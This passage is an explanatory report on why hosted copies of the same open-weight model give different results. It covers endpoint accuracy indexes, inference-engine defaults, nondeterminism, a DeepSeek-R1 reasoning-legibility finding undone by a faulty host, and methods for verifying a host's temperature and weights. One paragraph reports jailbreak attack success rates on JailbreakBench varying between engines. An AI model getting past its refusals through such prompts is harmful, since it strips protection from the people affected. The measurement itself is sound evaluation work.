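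Epoch AI's list of faults includes the Bedrock failure, output limits and timeouts, but no wrong temperature or top-p. This is only weak evidence that hosts apply these two settings correctly, because a cut-off answer or an error message is visible in the log, while an answer sampled at the wrong top-p looks like any other. Epoch AI also found that hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models such as Qwen3. Early bugs, which hosts fix over time, would explain this better than a lasting difference in defaults.

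### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) began making such comparisons regularly in August 2026. Its Endpoint Accuracy Index compares each endpoint, the address at which a host offers a particular model, with a copy of the official weights that the firm runs on hardware it rents or owns. The index gives the result as a percentage of that reference. The *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* lists three equally weighted tests and the likely reasons for failing each.

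| Test | Questions | Runs | Likely reasons for a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (BFCL) | 500 | 3 | Faulty parsing of tool calls, limits on tools or context |
| Hard expert questions (HLE) | 250 | 10 | Output limits, reduced effort, quantization |
| Long documents (AA-LCR) | 25 | 10 | Short context window, shortened input, empty replies |

The requests use the developer's recommended temperature, or 0.6 for reasoning models with no recommendation. They also use the highest reasoning mode and the highest output limit that the endpoint supports. A low output cap therefore counts against the host, which is appropriate because customers can't raise it.

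The pattern across the three tests helps identify why hosts' scores differ. On gpt-oss-120b, some endpoints scored 22% on tool calls, against 37% for the reference. Artificial Analysis attributes the differences on this test to how hosts parse and format the calls. On GLM-5.2, the endpoints with the tightest output limits scored no more than half as high as the reference on the expert questions. Most endpoints of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own endpoint scored slightly above it.

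Some gpt-oss-120b endpoints also produced far fewer reasoning tokens than others at the same requested effort. Azure had fixed that kind of fault a year earlier. For GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, the lowest-scoring endpoints produced about half as many tokens as the reference.

The index flags an endpoint only if a 95% confidence interval around its result excludes the reference. The width of that interval depends on how much the runs vary and how many there are. With ten runs, the margin for one endpoint's average is about 0.7 times the standard deviation between runs. With three, as in the tool-call test, it is about 2.5 times, so that test can detect a small fault only if its runs are very stable. Version 1.1, released on November 9, 2026, narrowed the intervals for long documents and added GLM-5.3 Flash and Muse Spark Open. Each result applies to the endpoint only on the date it was measured.

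### Five engines with the same settings

Live hosts differ in many ways at once. Pape and colleagues removed most of these differences by running everything on one H100 GPU, with 16-bit weights, greedy decoding, one request at a time and prompts they formatted themselves. They compared five engines, with Transformers as the reference, on five models and four benchmarks. These are the GSM8K scores, in percent, for the two models with the widest gaps.

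| Engine | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 78.47 | 84.23 |
| vLLM | 78.32 | 83.85 |
| SGLang | 78.24 | 84.23 |
| llama.cpp | 78.24 | 84.15 |
| LMDeploy | 73.54 | 84.53 |
| Ollama | 61.87 | 74.30 |

Four of the six programs agree within half a point on both models. The outliers had hidden defaults, one of which changed the prompt rather than the decoding. Ollama added the special token that many models use to mark the beginning of the text, even though the prompt was already complete, so the token presumably appeared twice. LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model.

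Removing the extra token raised LMDeploy's DeepSeek score to 78.24%, closing almost the whole gap. In Ollama, it raised Llama's score by 8.34 points and DeepSeek's by 7.35. Turning off Ollama's repetition penalty, the other hidden default, raised Llama's score by 1.67 points and DeepSeek's by 11.67. Llama's low score in Ollama therefore came mostly from the prompt and DeepSeek's more from a setting, though from the scores alone both looked like an engine that scores 10 points or more too low.

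Pape and colleagues changed one thing at a time, so they can't say exactly what share of the gap the two defaults explain together. For Llama, the separate gains add up to 10.0 points, about the size of Ollama's 9.9-point gap to Transformers. For DeepSeek, they add up to 19.0 points, more than the 16.6-point gap, so the two effects probably overlap.

The remaining differences are smaller and have no consistent direction. Engines store results for prompt text they have already processed to save time, which changes the order of some additions. Switching this off in Ollama raised DeepSeek's GPQA score by 3.5 points, or seven questions, while in llama.cpp it lowered the score by one question. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number of GPUs can also alter answers under greedy decoding. An evaluator who has matched every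 setting still can't rule out such numerical differences as the cause of a three- or four-point gap on GPQA.

Two hosts can also behave more differently than their scores show. Ollama and Transformers disagreed on 27% of DeepSeek's GSM8K answers, although their scores were 16.6 points apart. On GPQA, the same model's answers were on average over 9,000 tokens shorter on Ollama than on Transformers. Pape and colleagues recommend publishing the result for each question, which lets others compare hosts question by question.

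Engine choice rarely changed how the models ranked: their order matched the one under Transformers in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception was a close pair on GPQA, where Qwen3 4B led the DeepSeek model by 2.5 points in Transformers and trailed it by half a point in LMDeploy. The gaps between engines were about as large at temperature 0.7.

On JailbreakBench, which tests whether adversarial prompts can get past a model's refusals, the attack success rate against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 points between engines. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks consistently. The search for causes covered only GSM8K and GPQA, so the 8.9 points could come from the extra token, the penalty or numerical differences, and can't be attributed to decoding settings.

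Readers can seldom investigate published results this way. Of the 9,018 papers in Pape and colleagues' survey, only 3,860 linked to a GitHub repository that listed the software it needs, and such lists don't always give exact versions. Another 460 linked to repositories that had been deleted, were empty or contained no code. The counts are approximate because a language model did most of the sorting, with manual checks on random samples.

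### Hosts that disagree with themselves

A fixed difference in settings between two hosts should produce two different but stable patterns of answers, but Higton and colleagues often found instability within a single host. They used eight models through OpenRouter to classify the ideology of sentences from British manifestos, running each sentence 100 times per model at temperature 0. Their requests reached 33 hosts. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label all 100 times. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within hosts rather than between them. The same task at temperature 0 was perfectly reproducible on the researchers' own hardware.

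The requirement of 100 identical labels is strict. If each classification had a 1% chance of getting an unusual label, only about 37% of sentences would pass. The lower figures therefore don't mean that most labels were unreliable. But a single run still can't serve as an exact record, because sending the same request again may give a slightly different dataset.

The result also doesn't show why the hosts' outputs varied. A host may have ignored the temperature setting and sampled, or it may have applied temperature 0 and still varied because of numerical differences under changing load or because it ran several versions of its software at once. The own-hardware runs show only that the models can be repeatable at temperature 0. Pinning OpenRouter to one host, the usual advice, would have removed less than half of the variation for those five models.

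### The DeepSeek-R1 reasoning that became readable

A change of host undermined one published finding. A 2025 paper by Arun Jose reported that some reasoning models write chains of thought that people can't read. For part of the evidence, DeepSeek-R1 answered 100 GPQA-Diamond questions, given without the answer options, three times each. GPT-4o scored how illegible the reasoning was. The requests went through OpenRouter, which sent them all to the host Targon.

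In April 2026 another researcher repeated the experiment with Jose's code but used the host Novita. Higher scores mean less readable reasoning.

| Measure | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Answers scored 5 or higher | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Answers scored 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The drop in illegibility is too large to be chance. Novita's copy was also more accurate: on questions where Targon's average illegibility was at least 7, Targon's copy answered wrongly 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. This suggests that Targon's copy was damaged, and that its gibberish was not a useful private language for the model.

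Nobody showed that decoding settings caused the difference. Both hosts apparently ran the model in 8-bit precision, and the requests were the same apart from the host. A very high temperature without truncation can produce text like this, but a bug in the engine or badly converted weights could too. Greedy requests to Targon might have helped locate the problem, since readable answers would have suggested that it was in the sampling step, and gibberish that it was in an earlier step. There was also no official version to compare against, because DeepSeek no longer offered R1 through its own interface.

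An earlier attempt at the re-run sent some requests to a third host, Azure. Many of Azure's replies had no final answer, apparently because the model ran out of tokens while still reasoning, so the researcher repeated everything on Novita alone.

Jose found the re-run convincing and accepted in a public reply that bad hosting had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose said the right check would have been to test the model's capability on several hosts first. Jose still found some other results interesting, including signs that models get some use out of illegible reasoning.

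### Testing whether a host rejects wrong values

Moonshot AI has the most direct evidence that users and hosts get settings wrong. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes complaints about odd benchmark scores after the release of K2 Thinking. Moonshot traced "a significant portion" of them to misused decoding parameters. The company gives no number and has some interest in blaming the set-up rather than its model, but it acted on the finding by enforcing temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95 for thinking mode on its own interface. It then found further gaps between its own service and other hosts that settings did not obviously explain.

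The Kimi Vendor Verifier starts by checking the settings. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, which documents one version of this check, describes eleven short requests for each mode. One request leaves out the settings. Five set temperature, top-p, the two subtractive penalties and the number of answers to their correct values, one at a time, and the host should accept them. The other five set wrong values, and the host should reject them with error code 400. Timeouts and server faults don't count as rejections, so an unreliable host can't pass by accident.

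This check takes little time or money, but it tests only whether the host accepts or rejects a value. A host could reject a temperature of 0.6 as required and then sample at 0.8 because of a bug. The check also fails any host that accepts 0.6 and applies it correctly, as an ordinary vLLM server does. It doesn't cover top-k, min-p or multiplicative repetition penalties.

When a host accepts a setting, that doesn't prove the setting works either, as the case of Opus 4.7 on OpenRouter showed. The same thing happened in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave language models a graduate economics exam. OpenRouter accepted requests to run OpenAI's reasoning models at temperature 0, but the models ran at their internal default.

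After the settings check, Kimi's verifier runs benchmarks that each expose a particular kind of fault. A five-minute text-recognition test covers image input, and AIME 2025 covers long answers, where quantization and memory bugs can cause more errors. For comparison, Moonshot publishes its own AIME 2025 score of 98.4% over 32 runs with a limit of 98,304 tokens. A full evaluation takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. A host that passes the settings check but scores well below Moonshot's results probably has another kind of fault.

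### Measuring the temperature from the answers

An evaluator can also estimate the temperature that a host really uses. The method needs a prompt whose first answer token varies, and a local copy of the model to compare with. At temperature $T$, token A is $e^{(z_A - z_B)/T}$ times as likely as token B. If the local copy at temperature 1 picks A $r_{\text{ref}}$ times as often as B, and the host picks it $r_{\text{host}}$ times as often, the host's temperature is

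$$T_{\text{host}} = \frac{\ln r_{\text{ref}}}{\ln r_{\text{host}}}$$

With the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the first section, the local copy picks A 2.7 times as often as B at temperature 1.0. A host that rescales a requested temperature of 1.0 to 0.3, as DeepSeek's interface once did, picks A 28 times as often. The natural logs of these ratios are about 1 and 3.33, so the formula gives a temperature of $1/3.33$, or 0.3. In 200 one-token requests, B would appear about seven times, and the estimate would have an uncertainty range of roughly 0.25 to 0.4, which is narrow enough to rule out 1.0.

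Telling a wrong temperature from quantization takes more than one prompt, because both change the gap between two logits. A wrong temperature gives about the same $T_{\text{host}}$ on every prompt, while quantization widens some gaps and narrows others, so the estimates scatter. Truncation can also distort the estimate. In the example, a host that applied temperature 0.3 and then top-p 0.95 would return only A, which looks like greedy decoding. The evaluator should therefore choose prompts with several likely answers.

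Without a local copy, the evaluator can only check whether answers vary more at a higher temperature, as with Gemini 3.7 Flash. In the three-token example, fifty requests at temperature 0.5 and fifty at 2 would usually show the difference. A host that reuses stored replies for identical prompts would appear to ignore the temperature. The test is also less useful for models that reason before they answer, because they sample many hidden tokens before the first visible one.

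Token counts are the better check for effort levels and output caps. But two hosts with different top-p values may return answers of the same average length, so matching token counts don't prove that the hosts use the same settings.

### Comparing a host with a local copy

Statistical tests can detect a difference between hosts without assuming its cause. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares one answer per prompt from the host with 100 from a local copy of the model run with the same settings. The test scores each answer by how far down its words are in the local model's list of likely tokens, then ranks the host's answer among the local ones. If the host runs the same model in the same way, its answers are equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so landing too often at one end or in the middle indicates a difference.

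With 100 prompts per trial, the test flagged Llama 3.2 3B in 96% of trials on the host Nebius and 99% on Novita. It flagged the same model in only 9% of trials on a different type of graphics processor. But we can't tell from this result whether the two hosts used different settings, a different template or lower precision. The test also mostly missed 8-bit quantization, so a host that passes may still differ from the reference.

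In the same study, the choice of comparison led to a false alarm. An older test that compares text character by character flagged Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service in every trial, while the ranking test flagged it in 19%. The service was leaving out a space at the start of each answer. When Zhu and colleagues put it back, the older test's rate fell to 21%.

### Replaying a host's random draws

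The most precise check removes the randomness by fixing the seed, the starting value from which software generates random numbers. The same seed always gives the same numbers. In the method *DiFR* describes, the verifier sends the host a seed, receives the answer, and then recomputes each step on a trusted copy of the model to see which token the host should have picked.

Many engines sample by adding a random number $g_i$, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit and taking the largest sum $z_i + T g_i$. This gives the same probabilities as the softmax formula. Suppose the logits of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the seed produces the numbers 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3. At temperature 1 the sums are 2.1, 2.5 and −0.3, so the host should pick B. At temperature 0.5 they are 2.05, 1.75 and −0.15, so it picks A. A verifier who expects temperature 1 sees A instead of B and records the gap between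 their sums at that temperature, here 0.4. Averaging these gaps over many tokens separates a real fault from rounding.

In the tests, over 98% of tokens matched between honest set-ups. The method detected 4-bit quantization within about 300 tokens, and for Llama 3.1 8B it detected a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 within a few thousand. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard version could reliably detect the same temperature change when the host and the verifier used the same kind of hardware, but not when the trusted runs came from several kinds, even with 10,000 tokens.

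In one experiment, a lower temperature hid a fault in the model's weights from a check simpler than the seed-based method. This check measures how improbable the host's tokens are on average according to the trusted copy. Quantization to 4 bits raises this average, and a lower temperature reduces it. When the researchers lowered the 4-bit model's temperature to about 0.89, the two effects cancelled, and the simpler check performed hardly better than chance. The seed-based method still detected the fault. An evaluator who finds normal average probabilities therefore can't conclude that both the settings and the weights are right.

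Seed-based checks need the model's weights, so outsiders can't use them on closed models. They also need a host that accepts a seed and uses a known sampling procedure, and many hosts don't offer this. The tests did not cover speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one checks them.

Greedy requests don't need a seed. In November 2025, the audit of Llama 3.1 8B mentioned in the first section sent greedy requests to five hosts, with 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 tokens per host. Groq's answers were close to those of a 16-bit copy, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit copy, which is what SiliconFlow advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their divergence.

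Comparing hosts at temperature 0 rules out temperature, top-p, top-k and min-p as causes of any gap, provided the hosts really decode greedily. If two hosts agree on greedy requests but differ clearly when they sample, the sampling settings are the most likely cause. If they already differ on greedy requests, the evaluator should first check the prompt, penalties, output limit and precision. However, agreement at temperature 0 doesn't show which top-p a host applies at temperature 0.7, and a dishonest host could serve the full model for greedy requests and a cheaper one for everything else.
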